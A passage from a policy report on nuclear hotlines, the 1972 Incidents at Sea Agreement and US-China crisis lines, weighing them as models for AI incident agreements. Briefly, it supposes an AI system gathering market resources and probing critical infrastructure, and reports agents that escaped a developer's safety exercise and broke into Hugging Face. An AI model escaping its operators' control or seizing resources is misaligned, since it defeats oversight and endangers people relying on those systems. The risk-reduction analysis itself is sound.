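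Advance notice of a launch does not remove all risk. When Putin announced a special regime for his nuclear forces at the start of the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States postponed a missile test even though it could have given the usual notice.

China has no such centre and showed no interest when the United States proposed one, but it did notify Washington before testing an intercontinental missile in September 2024. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) reports that the State Department complained of receiving only a few hours' notice and few details before China's submarine missile test on 6 July 2026. In a joint statement the following month, the United States and 40 other countries called for at least 24 hours' notice. China's ambassador dismissed the statement as political and replied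 that his country's earlier notices had been voluntary and did not bind it. Without an agreement, China decides before each test whether to give notice and how much to disclose.

### The 2013 extension to cyber incidents

In June 2013 the United States and Russia extended these arrangements to computer security. Under a joint statement published by the Obama administration (2013), the two countries' computer emergency teams would share technical information about threats, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers would carry urgent messages about cyber incidents, and officials in the White House and the Kremlin would have a direct line for dangerous situations. According to Arms Control Law's *Call Me, Maybe* (2013), the centres could also carry "formal inquiries", so a government that suspected the other of an attack could ask about it.

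The two governments seem to have made little use of the link for cyber messages. From 2017 to 2022 the US centre handled 26 of them, including those from a separate European scheme, compared with nearly 12,900 messages under New START. The subject probably explains the difference more than the link does. A country that tests a missile expects others to see it and is happy to say whose it is, but a country that breaks into another's computers wants to avoid being detected or identified, so it won't announce the operation however good the channel is.

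### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket. They had notified the Russian Foreign Ministry beforehand, as usual, but the notice never reached the Ministry of Defence. Early-warning crews detected the rocket but did not know what it was, and its flight matched a Soviet-era scenario for the start of an American nuclear attack.

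Accounts differ on how dangerous the next few minutes were. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe the incident as perhaps one of the closest nuclear calls ever, and write that President Boris Yeltsin put his strategic forces on high alert and discussed with his commanders whether to activate the "nuclear briefcases" used to authorize a strike. Sokov and colleagues agree that the command system for Russia's strategic forces went into action, but say the Russians resolved the incident quickly by themselves. In both accounts, a peaceful rocket set off a nuclear alert while relations between Moscow and Washington were very good.

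The Norwegians had done everything asked of them. The failure happened between two Russian ministries, where no foreign government could see or correct it. The hotline had the same limit in 1967. After a notice arrives, it has to pass through several offices, and the small chances of failure add up. If four offices each pass it on correctly 95% of the time, it reaches the radar crews only 81% of the time.

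Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that the notice would have arrived if Norway had sent it to the Russian risk reduction centre, which is part of the Ministry of Defence. That seems likely, since the message would have started in the right ministry. But nobody outside Russia knows why the original notice went missing, so it is hard to be sure that sending it to the centre would have worked. Gottemoeller may also be inclined to think well of the American centre, since it is in the State Department, where she used to run arms control.

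The 1971 agreement did not help either. Russian radar had picked up an unidentified object that the officers watching it thought might mean nuclear war, and Article 3 seems to require an immediate message to the other side in that case. Sokov and colleagues describe no such message and consider contact with Washington unnecessary because the alarm passed so quickly. Officers who think an attack may have begun have only minutes and little reason to use them to ask the suspected attacker.

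### India's missile of March 2022, and the call of May 2025

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan. It crashed near the town of Mian Channu and killed no one. Pakistan reportedly prepared to strike back before deciding against it.

Sokov and colleagues list four hotlines between India and Pakistan: one between the armies' directors of military operations, dating from 1971; one between the prime ministers, from 1989; one between the foreign ministries, from 2005, meant specifically for preventing nuclear incidents; and one from 2011 for warnings about militant attacks. India did not call Pakistan about the launch, and its defence ministry said publicly two days later that a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had caused it. By then Pakistan's military had already announced the intrusion at a press conference.

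India and Pakistan also had notification agreements, but none covered this launch. One applies to flight tests of ballistic missiles, and the BrahMos is a cruise missile. Another, from 2007, applies to accidents with nuclear weapons, and this missile carried no warhead. The Indian officers who knew what had happened therefore had no clear duty to report it, and doing so would have meant admitting a serious mistake to an enemy before their own superiors had worked out the cause. India has not explained its silence, but those are ordinary reasons for an organisation to wait. A standard form would have helped by requiring only three statements: the missile is ours, we did not mean to fire it, and no others are coming. An officer can send that within minutes, before the cause is known.

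India and Pakistan successfully used the hotline between their directors of military operations in May 2025. India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, and the two countries fought for four days. On 10 May Pakistan's director telephoned his Indian counterpart, and they agreed to stop all firing and military action on land, at sea and in the air from 5 p.m. Indian time. They spoke again on 12 May.

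This call was a negotiation between two senior officers with authority to settle something, and it was possible only because both governments had decided to stop fighting. It is unclear how much the line itself contributed. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) credits the United States with helping the two sides reduce the risk that spring, whereas India maintains that the two armies arranged the cease-fire directly. Still, the same link had been available in March 2022, when a few sentences would have been enough and neither side had to make concessions.

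### A 1971 agreement for AI?

Under the "AI Incidents Measures Agreement" that Ruhl proposed, the United States and China could agree to discuss AI incidents on the hotlines they already have. In one of his examples, China learns that an advanced AI system built by a company in a third country is behaving strangely, accumulating resources on stock markets and trying to get into systems connected to critical infrastructure. China calls the United States, and the two may have only minutes to act together. This is close to Article 3, under which a government reports something odd it has detected. Article 3 may be the easiest part to copy, because neither side has to admit fault.

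Accident notices would be harder to carry over to AI, because a government might first have to learn from a private company that the system causing the trouble came from its own country. The Indian case suggests how long an institution may hesitate even when it knows the missile was its own.

Ruhl's suggested notices of major training runs would be the counterpart of Article 4. He pointed to a 2023 US executive order that required companies to report such runs to the government, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. The comparison with missiles is weak in two ways.

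A launch happens at a known moment, and the other side's satellites and radar will detect it even without notice. A training run lasts for weeks or months, and satellites would not reveal an unannounced one. Developers also pause and restart runs and keep improving a model after the main run ends, so negotiators would have to choose an arbitrary threshold of computing power, and a developer could stay below it by splitting the work.

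This matters because much of the reassurance in a notification system comes from silence. A government that has received no notice and seen no launch can be fairly confident that there was none. Suppose officials think it equally likely that a rival reports every listed event or that it hides three a year, and let *v* be the chance that they would spot any one hidden event. If a year passes and they spot nothing, the probability that the rival is hiding events is

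(1 − *v*)³ / (1 + (1 − *v*)³).

If *v* is 90%, as it might be for missiles, the probability falls from 50% to about 0.1%. If *v* is 10%, it falls only to 42%, and the officials have learned little from a quiet year.

The other weakness is that a notice of a large training run would not reassure a rival. A missile notice calms people because it replaces a frightening explanation (an attack) with a harmless one (a test). A training notice would instead confirm the rival's fear that the other country is building a more powerful model. Notices could also miss the most important developments. Anthropic's recent acceleration, which METR did not attribute to faster growth in training compute, might have produced no unusual notices.

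Ruhl's suggestion that each side announce new military systems that use AI fits the model better. Armed forces own those systems and decide when to deploy them. Forces often exercise with them where others can watch, so the receiver can compare the notice with what it sees. A false notice might still go undetected for a while, because an autonomous drone can look the same as a remotely piloted one.

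The most useful part of the 1971 text for dealing with a reported AI breakthrough may be the least demanding one, the right in Article 5 to ask for information. The 2013 cyber arrangement turned this into a formal inquiry. A duty officer in Beijing could use such a right to ask about a rumour before it was confirmed, without a president having to admit that he was worried. His American counterpart would then have to get an answer from a private company, and Article 5 does not oblige him to reply.

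## The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement to make encounters between their navies safer. Their ships and aircraft met often, sometimes a few metres apart, and a captain could have only seconds to decide whether the other crew was bluffing, careless or about to fire. American and Chinese writers have since proposed the agreement as a model for drones and other autonomous systems.

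### Collisions, buzzing and mock attacks

Early in the Cold War, most of the killing happened in the air. The naval historian David Winkler, quoted by the Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018), says that more than a hundred American and Soviet airmen died between 1945 and 1960 in a series of mostly one-sided duels. In a review of Winkler's *Incidents at Sea*, the standard history, Bogart (2018) remarked that the war was hot at sea even though it stayed cold on land.

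American and Soviet ships began to get in each other's way in the 1960s. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association for American naval officers, gives Winkler's explanation: Admiral Sergei Gorshkov had enlarged the Soviet navy after the Cuban missile crisis and the Vietnam War had drawn in the Americans, so the two fleets were sailing close together. On 10 May 1967 the Soviet destroyer Besslednyy scraped the American destroyer USS Walker in the Sea of Japan, and a second Soviet destroyer hit the Walker the next day. A year later a Soviet Tu-16 bomber flew low past the aircraft carrier USS Essex in the Norwegian Sea, then crashed into the water, killing its crew.

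Crews also aimed weapons at each other and shone searchlights into each other's bridges. A mock attack looks the same as the first seconds of a real one, and a captain who waits to find out which it is may lose his ship. American rules of engagement oblige commanders to defend themselves against "demonstrated hostile intent" as well as an actual attack, so a pilot who was only showing off could have started a battle.

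The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Naval staffs negotiated the agreement in only two sessions of nine days, which Smith's encyclopedia entry, *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes to their practical approach and the lack of publicity. President Nixon was due in Moscow in May 1972, which gave them a deadline. Gorshkov and the US Secretary of the Navy, John Warner, signed the agreement on 25 May, during Nixon's visit.

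### What the text requires

The agreement does not limit how many ships either side has or what weapons they carry. Its main rules concern behaviour:

- Ships must steer to avoid collisions, must not interfere with the other side's formations and must avoid manoeuvring in areas of heavy traffic.
- A ship that is watching the other side's ships must keep far enough away not to endanger or "embarrass" them, a seaman's term for getting in the way of a ship's manoeuvres.
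- Ships must not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or light up their bridges.
- Pilots must approach with the greatest caution. They must not make mock attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop dangerous objects near them.
- Ships manoeuvring near each other must use accepted international signals, and must tell the other side's vessels when submarines are exercising nearby.

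The ban on mock attacks prevents accidents and makes real threats easier to recognise. While crews aim their guns at each other every week, a captain learns nothing from seeing a gun turn towards him. If they stop, the same movement becomes a real warning. The signals also make a ship's intentions clearer. A carrier has to hold a steady course into the wind to launch aircraft, and its captain can announce this with flags or lights that a Soviet crew will understand without an interpreter.

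Each side also gives notice, normally three to five days ahead, of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. After an incident, the two navies exchange information through their naval attachés, the officers who represent them at the embassies in Moscow and Washington. Complaints therefore pass between naval officers, and a minor collision need not become a diplomatic dispute between the foreign ministries. Delegations meet once a year to review the incidents.

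At its first meeting, the agreement's consultative committee found that the ban on mock attacks did not protect merchant ships or other non-military vessels. The two sides fixed this with a protocol in which each promised not to simulate attacks on the other's non-military ships. It took effect when they signed it on 22 May 1973, according to the library record for the State Department's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas* (1973).

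### What the negotiators left out

Soviet negotiators wanted the agreement to specify how close ships and aircraft could come to each other. The US Navy refused, insisting that crews follow the international rules for avoiding collisions, which are based on the risk a manoeuvre creates. The Soviet side gave way on the understanding that the two governments could return to the question.

A fixed distance is easy to check, but 500 metres may be safe for two slow ships and far too close for a jet. It might also encourage crews to go up to the limit, and it would have hampered the close surveillance that both navies wanted. The U.S. Naval Institute article nevertheless suggests that it may be time to set distances for aircraft, because radar and satellite navigation have made them easy to measure and commanders still have to guess at a pilot's intentions. Russian officials have also kept asking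 for fixed distances, and in 2016 a former commander of the Black Sea Fleet complained that the agreement did not specify any.

The Federation of American Scientists' summary of the agreement mentions submarines only in the rule about warning vessels of exercises nearby, and it lists no rule for encounters between two submerged submarines. A likely reason is secrecy, since submarines survive by staying hidden. A crew secretly following another submarine cannot exchange signals with it or report a near miss to an attaché without revealing itself.

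### Fewer incidents, and how much détente explains

According to the Federation of American Scientists, US Secretary of the Navy John Lehman said in 1985 that incidents had become far rarer than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Winkler's history reaches the same conclusion, as does *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The study adds that the agreement did not eliminate collisions and near-collisions.

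These are judgements by people who knew the record. Yearly totals would need careful interpretation anyway, because they include only the incidents that officers report, and one persistent crew can change them. In April 1980, for example, the US Navy complained of eight incidents involving a single ship.

Some of the fall in incidents would probably have happened without the agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it during détente, the easing of tension between them in the 1970s. American forces were leaving Vietnam, so the fleets had less reason to crowd into the same waters. In October 1972, governments also signed new international rules for preventing collisions, which applied to every ship at sea.

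However, détente cannot explain why the number stayed low. Détente was over by 1980, and Lehman was speaking during some of the worst years of the Cold War. If good relations had been keeping the ships apart, the collisions should have returned. Lehman was also unlikely to flatter Moscow, since he was expanding the US Navy to fight the Soviet one.

The best evidence is his account of what followed specific complaints. At a press conference in 1983, he said that when the Americans noticed a pattern of Soviet harassment, they raised it at the next annual meeting "and those practices stopped". After the Soviets objected to how American fighters closed in on their bombers, the US Navy changed its procedures. A general improvement in relations would not explain why the practices that changed were the ones the other side had just complained about.

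Other countries copied the agreement. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members with such agreements, from the United States in 1972 to Turkey, which signed with Russia in 2004. Britain did not sign until 1986, which suggests it watched the American agreement for some years first. The network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016) sets out the 1972 rules alongside newer ones against aiming hazardous lasers or signal rockets at ships, so negotiators can evidently add rules as technology changes.

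### Surviving Afghanistan

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 gave Washington a reason to stop meeting Soviet officers. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes a separate dispute that soon arose between the two navies. In spring 1980 the US Navy sent a landing ship, USS Harlan County, to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. The Americans accused Soviet ships and aircraft of violating the agreement six times between 11 and 18 April, and twice more by 26 April, and protested to the Soviet naval attaché.

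The head of the US Navy, Admiral Thomas Hayward, considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow on 12 May. Another admiral suggested a ninety-day delay. A Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued against postponement because the Soviets could claim that the Americans had breached the agreement and that both sides had to renegotiate it. He also argued that the Americans could use the review to seek redress for the treatment of the Harlan County, so cancelling it would punish the Americans rather than the Soviets. The US delegation went to Moscow.

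After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Americans showed their displeasure by cutting back the social events around the talks. When the Soviets hosted, the Americans refused lavish events outside the capital. This annoyed the Soviets, who kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. Soviet visitors to the United States had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 they saw the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden store in Virginia. The talks themselves stayed cordial through 1983.

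The Soviet officers' remark about Afghanistan, though evasive, shows why the agreement lasted. Navies dealt with navies, and an admiral could raise a dangerous manoeuvre without having to defend his government's foreign policy. The delegations met in private, so neither had to look tough for the newspapers. According to the publisher's description of *Incidents at Sea* at The Portobello Bookshop, Winkler argues that officers on both sides shared the bonds of seamen and could put ideology aside. Each admiral also had a selfish reason to be frank, because a collision could drown sailors on both ships and he needed the other side's help to protect his own crews.

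The agreement has worked less well since the collapse of the Soviet Union. The U.S. Navy reported a review meeting in July 2017, but there had been gaps of several years between meetings. In April 2016 Russian attack aircraft made repeated low passes over the destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Baltic Sea, and in February 2017 another flew within 200 yards of USS Porter at more than 500 knots. With Russian troops in Ukraine, nobody expected a celebration of the agreement's fiftieth anniversary in May 2022, but Winkler thought its survival was worth marking because its negotiators had designed it for tense times.

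### The Black Sea collisions of 1988

On 12 February 1988 two American warships, the cruiser USS Yorktown and the destroyer USS Caron, entered Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea to assert a right of innocent passage. This right lets a ship cross another country's coastal waters if it does nothing threatening. The Soviet Union did not accept that foreign warships had that right there. A Soviet frigate, the Bezzavetny, pushed into the Yorktown, and a smaller one pushed into the Caron. The Yorktown suffered minor hull damage.

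Writers disagree about whether this breached the 1972 agreement. The CNAS study counts Soviet shouldering in the 1980s as a case of a state violating such an agreement once it became inconvenient. The U.S. Naval Institute article treats the collisions as mainly a matter for the law of the sea, and the 1972 rules did apply only to the high seas. On either reading, the crews understood each other. Each was enforcing its government's view of the law, and rules about steering and signals could not settle which view was correct.

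The governments had to settle the legal question separately. In 1989 they published a joint interpretation under which all ships, including warships, may exercise innocent passage without asking permission.

China does not accept that position. UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* argues that this disagreement is a reason for Washington not to sign such an agreement with Beijing, since the Americans and Soviets at least shared an interest in free navigation. It also objects that China's navy lacks global reach, but that objection has weakened over time. The legal objection is stronger. Near the Chinese coast, a collision may result from an order to enforce a claim, as one did in the Black Sea, and better navigation rules would not prevent it.

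### Proposals for an autonomous incidents agreement

Extending the 1972 agreement to machines has support from both countries. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the US government, published its final report. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security noted that week that the report had a chapter on the risks of autonomous weapons (CNAS, 2021). According to Ruhl, the commission suggested an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the 1972 one.

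Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz had set out a similar plan two months earlier in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). They wanted rules for autonomous ships and aircraft, particularly in disputed areas, along with notice of deployments and a way for the two militaries to consult, perhaps by hotline. The proposed rules would cover only behaviour that outsiders can see, such as whether a drone keeps its distance. An arms control agreement about the drone's software would be hard to verify because outsiders cannot inspect the code.

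Horowitz and Scharre also discussed marking drones with lights, paint or radio broadcasts to show how autonomous they are. The comparison with 1972 is weaker here because a crew can see a gun pointed at their ship, but a light that means "no human is steering" could be false. They acknowledged that states would need strong incentives to mark their drones truthfully, and warned that a signal people trust but misunderstand could be worse than none.

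According to the 2024 CNAS study, each side could verify where the other's drones are, how they move, what they broadcast and sometimes whether they carry weapons. It probably could not tell whether a human was controlling a drone, or what the drone would do if attacked. The study therefore recommends rules about behaviour, starting with a declaration by the United States and its allies, then small additions to existing US–China arrangements, and finally a fuller agreement. That agreement would include radio frequencies for contacting drones and a promise not to blind their navigation sensors, and either side could suspend most of it at any time.

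The study also recommends a way for a drone to show that its operators have lost control of it. An automatic signal before a collision is more convincing than an excuse afterwards. A government could still fake the signal and send the drone in deliberately, but if it did so often, the other side would notice the repeated malfunctions near the same island.

Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the People's Liberation Army, argued in February 2020 for confidence-building measures with the United States, including on military AI, and used the 1972 agreement as an example. CNAS took this as a sign of interest in at least some parts of the Chinese military, but one officer's article does not commit his government. According to the 2024 study, Beijing tends to see trust as a condition for verification, while Western governments hope that verification will create trust.

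There are two main doubts about these proposals. The first is that rules collapse when states gain by breaking them. Before the First World War, the law required warships to stop merchant ships and provide for their crews' safety, but a submarine that surfaced to do so could easily be sunk, so submarines attacked without warning. The second is that such measures may not work once a crisis is full-blown, as scenario exercises reported by War on the Rocks suggest. The United States and China have had air and sea incidents despite agreements of 1998 and 2014. But the Harlan County case suggests that a breach need not end an agreement if both sides keep meeting, and supporters quoted in Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* argue that states should act while military AI is still taking shape.

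### When there is no crew to lose

The 1972 rules worked partly because a captain who broke them endangered his own sailors. Drones remove that restraint because they have no crew aboard. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea and flew in front of it, and a collision brought the drone down. According to CNAS (2024), this would have violated the agreement "if the aircraft had been crewed".

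A simple model shows how much the crew matters. Let *b* be what a commander gains by harassing the other side, *a* the chance that it causes a collision and *k* the cost of a collision to his own side. Let *r* be the chance that the other side identifies him and complains, and *m* what the complaint costs him. Harassment is worthwhile when

*b* > *a* × *k* + *r* × *m*.

If removing the crew cuts *k* to a hundredth, and complaints do him no harm, he will accept a risk of collision a hundred times as high for the same gain. The loss of a drone is also less likely to start a war than the death of a pilot, so there may be more incidents but fewer serious ones. The 2024 CNAS study identifies some value in this, since destroying a drone lets leaders respond without killing people.

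Both terms on the right are close to zero when software agents meet in a computer network. Losing an agent matters little because its operator can run another copy. An agent carries no national markings, and the network's owner may take months to work out who sent it, or never find out. A government that spies with agents also wants them to stay hidden, so those agents are more like the submerged submarines that the 1972 negotiators left out than the destroyers they covered.

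A 1989 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to prevent certain dangerous military activities between their forces offers a partial precedent. It defines "interference with command and control networks" as actions that hamper, interrupt or limit the systems a military uses to control its people and equipment (United Nations, 1990). Negotiators could extend this definition to software agents and put some networks off limits, such as those that control nuclear forces. That would help because the most dangerous misreading is to mistake an agent spying in such a network for one preparing an attack. But each side would have to trust the other to comply where breaches are hard to see.

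The people who depend on a network could be compared to a ship's crew, since an agent that disables a power grid can kill hospital patients. But a collision at sea threatens both crews, while an agent mostly harms the side whose network it enters. The closest match to that shared danger is probably the risk that an agent escapes its own operator's control, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from their own developer's safety exercise. A government that releases poorly controlled agents against a rival could also find them in its own banks or ministries. That gives both governments a selfish reason to cooperate, although the risk is easier to ignore than a warship a few metres away.

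The agreement's annual review would be easier to copy than its rules. Engineers from both countries could bring records of the past year's encounters, complain about particular behaviour and see the next year whether it had stopped. But many of the engineers would work for private companies, and their records might reveal methods the companies wanted to protect. The engineers would also learn little from the meetings about a reported breakthrough, because a model that has never left its developer's computers has had no encounters to review.

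## Military crisis lines between the United States and China

American and Soviet naval officers kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Chinese officers have usually stopped meeting the Americans when relations worsened, and in several crises Beijing has not answered American calls. The two governments disagree about what a crisis line is for. The equipment isn't the problem, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, explains in Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline*.

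### What exists

Since 1998 the United States and China have agreed on five main arrangements:

| Year | Arrangement | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Leaders' line | A secure telephone link between the two presidents |
| 1998 | Military Maritime Consultative Agreement | Regular meetings of officers about safety at sea and in the air |
| 2008 | Defense Telephone Link | Calls between defence ministers or top commanders, with video since 2015 |
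| 2014 | Rules of behaviour for air and maritime encounters | Non-binding rules for ships and aircraft that meet |
| 2020 | Crisis Communications Working Group | Meetings of defence officials about how to communicate in a crisis |

The maritime agreement is the closest counterpart to the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. According to the Taiwanese news outlet UDN's *與川習會同時！中美在上海舉行海上軍事安全會議 商定明年還見* (2026), the maritime agreement was the first confidence-building measure between the two militaries. Senior officers meet annually, and smaller working groups prepare the details. In a second 2014 memorandum, the two sides agreed to notify each other of major military activities over the Defense Telephone Link.

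Some smaller lines also exist, at least on paper. *Thinking Strategically About Sino-American Crisis Management Mechanisms* (Stokes and Cooper, 2020) describes a 2015 link between the two countries' space operations centres. Before that, an American warning about a possible satellite collision went from the operations centre to the Pentagon, the State Department and the embassy in Beijing before reaching a Chinese official. Stokes and Cooper thought hopes for a similar cyber line had collapsed, and they could not tell whether a line between the presidents' special representatives, announced in 2013, had ever worked.

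The Defense Telephone Link matters most in a military crisis, but its name is misleading because calls must be arranged in advance. *General Milley's Engagements with the People's Liberation Army Leaders*, a memorandum to Congress by General Mark Milley, describes how he used the link as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior post in the US armed forces. His staff sent a request through the US embassy in Beijing to the Chinese military's office for international cooperation. Arranging a call took "days if not weeks", and he had no other way to reach the Chinese military. The 2008 agreement gives the receiving side 48 hours or more to respond, but it does not prevent officials from talking immediately.

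### Calls that went unanswered

In 1999, about a year after the two governments announced the leaders' line, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. President Bill Clinton tried to call the Chinese president, Jiang Zemin, who refused the call for several days and suspended contacts between the two militaries.

In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3 reconnaissance plane over the South China Sea, and the damaged American plane landed on the Chinese island of Hainan. According to *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026), China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the US ambassador. Michael Green, who was on the US National Security Council staff, told the Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* (2023) that President George W. Bush tried and failed 12 times to reach Chinese President Jiang Zemin. Green said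 the two countries' maritime agreement should have let the American commander in the Pacific quickly reach his Chinese equivalent, but "it didn't work."

The Defense Telephone Link did little better at first. In March 2009, when Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea, the Americans called but nobody answered, and the two sides did not speak until about 24 hours later. David Sedney, who had negotiated the link for the Pentagon, recalled that Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings. He said that on anything more sensitive, they promised to check with their leaders, and then nothing happened. The two militaries used the link only four times from its creation through 2014, according to a count by the political scientist Robert Pape, cited by Stokes and Cooper.

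The Chinese military did use the link when it had a request of its own. After American naval operations in the South China Sea, it used the link to ask for a call with the head of the US Navy.

### The war scare of October 2020

The link's best-known success came in the autumn of 2020, when some Chinese officials feared that President Trump would attack China to help his re-election. Relations were already very bad. In July the United States had ordered China to close its consulate in Houston, and China had closed the American one in Chengdu. According to Milley's timeline, Chinese scholars worried in August about a manufactured conflict, and state media speculated in late September about an "October Surprise". American press reports of a plan for drone attacks on islands in the South China Sea added to these fears.

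In mid-October Pentagon officials saw intelligence suggesting that Beijing feared a surprise strike, according to Axios' *Mark Milley's crisis*. One of its sources thought the Chinese were themselves relying on bad intelligence. Freeman and McFarland give some of the credit to Track 2 contacts, unofficial meetings of academics and retired officers, which also passed Chinese fears to the Pentagon. In 1983 Washington had no comparable warning about Able Archer.

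Defense Secretary Mark Esper had a civilian official assure the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, that the United States did not intend to attack, according to Good Morning America. On 22 October he directed Milley to contact his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng. The Crisis Communications Working Group first met by video on 28 and 29 October. Both sides agreed on the importance of timely communication in a crisis, according to a Pentagon statement reproduced by Defense-Aerospace (2020).

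Milley spoke to Li on 30 October, eight days after Esper's order. He later told senators his message was "We are not going to attack you", according to Rev's *Gen. Mark Milley Testimony on Calls with China Transcript* (2021). Milley could have said this even if it were false, but several things made it easier to believe.

Esper learned that a long-planned deployment to Asia would begin a couple of weeks early because of COVID quarantine rules. He postponed the exercise until after the election, telling colleagues that the last thing the Chinese needed to see was more planes. A government with no plan to attack loses little by postponing an exercise, whereas one preparing to strike would want those planes nearby. The postponement was therefore a credible signal, though a weak one, since the United States had other aircraft in the region.

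The Chinese government also made the promise public. According to Global Times' *China, US hold military talks for crisis communication; 'October Surprise' a rumor* (2020), its defence ministry announced on 29 October that Esper had denied the reports. The spokesman, Wu Qian, demanded that the United States match "its words to its deeds". If the Americans had then attacked, the whole world would have known that they had lied. The feared attack was also tied to the election, so Beijing could check the assurance once the election had passed quietly.

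The effect of the calls is harder to establish. Freeman and McFarland count them as a success, and the American officials in the Axios account thought the Chinese had received Esper's first message well. But no published Chinese document shows what Li or his superiors believed. Milley's timeline records reports on 30 January 2021 that Chinese forces were lowering their readiness, but Trump had left office by then, which could explain the change just as well.

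After that, the Chinese military was only sometimes willing to talk. Milley's staff asked for another call on 18 November, but it did not take place. In mid-December the Chinese refused to attend a meeting under the maritime agreement. On 31 December, after the Americans had tried again, the Chinese proposed a second call with Milley, which he made on 8 January 2021. They apparently wanted reassurance from the top American general even while they avoided routine talks.

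Some former officials doubt that the danger was real. One told The Washington Times (2021) that senior officials knew of no such intelligence, and the paper reported that the scare had stayed within the Pentagon. According to Fox News, Milley told the House Armed Services Committee that he and Esper had found the intelligence "persuasive". The Chinese ministry's public statement at least confirms that Beijing had raised the rumours or wanted an answer to them.

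When the book *Peril*, by Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, described Milley's calls in September 2021, Senator Marco Rubio accused him of undermining the president and called for his dismissal. The book claimed that Milley had promised to warn Li of any attack, which Axios could not confirm. Milley answered that he had coordinated both calls with the defence secretary's staff, and that eight people had sat in on the October call and eleven on the January one. Officers who reassure a rival may need such witnesses to defend themselves against accusations at home.

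### The 2022 suspensions and the balloon

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and Milley could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Beijing suspended military channels in protest, according to Diário de Notícias' *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito*. The meetings under the maritime agreement also stopped.

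The following February a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. Washington said it was spying, and Beijing called it a civilian weather balloon. Within hours of an American fighter shooting it down, Austin asked to speak to Wei over the Defense Telephone Link, but Wei declined. The Chinese defence ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue and had seriously violated international norms. American officials had believed the link was meant for this kind of event.

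Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to restore military contacts. The maritime meetings resumed in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. That September, Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Indo-Pacific, spoke to the head of China's Southern Theater Command.

Freeman and McFarland attribute the difference between 2020 and 2023 to what Beijing feared. In 2020 it thought that an American attack might be close and wanted reassurance. In 2023 it was angry but apparently did not think the loss of a balloon meant that a war was starting, so it could show its displeasure at little risk by refusing the call.

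### Chinese objections

Chinese scholars and officials have serious reasons for distrusting these lines, mainly that a hotline lets the stronger country act provocatively and then talk its way out of the consequences. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* suggests that American warships might sail closer to islands China claims, and American reconnaissance planes might fly along the Chinese coast more often, if their commanders knew a phone call could smooth over an accident. Most dangerous encounters between the two militaries have happened near China, so Chinese leaders have reason to see the line as protection for American patrols.

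Chinese officers also see an advantage in uncertainty, according to Green. Speaking from the American side, he thinks they "want us to be anxious and nervous", because a pilot who does not know how China will react may stay farther away. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that the Soviet Union could risk being open because it was roughly equal to the United States, and that China is not. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University likewise says Beijing puts secrecy and its ability to retaliate ahead of reassurance. Victor Cha of the Center for Strategic and International Studies disagrees that the unpredictability is deliberate. He thinks nobody in the Chinese military wants to take bad news to the top.

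Chinese generals also need political approval to speak. Information in the Chinese system mostly flows downwards, and a junior officer who talked to the Americans without permission could be accused of foreign influence. Even the defence minister has limited authority. Dong Jun, who held the post when the Jamestown Foundation examined the hotlines, did not sit on the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Officials therefore wait for the top leaders to agree on a position, which may take days, and on this account a call may go unanswered only because they do not yet have permission to answer it.

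Chinese officials want Washington to accept the legitimacy of China's political system and respect its "core interests", and they regard crisis lines as a distraction from those demands. Two scholars at China's National Defense University, Hu Yumin and Ma Yingjie, have argued that such measures cannot resolve the deeper conflicts between the two countries.

### The American case

American officials want a crisis call to correct false reports before someone acts on them, and they accept that it will not settle the status of Taiwan. Freeman and McFarland recall that in 1950 Washington received indirect warnings that China would enter the Korean War, but did not ask Beijing whether they were serious before China entered. Lyle Morris, a former Pentagon official, worries that another collision like the one in 2001 would now happen amid far more hostility.

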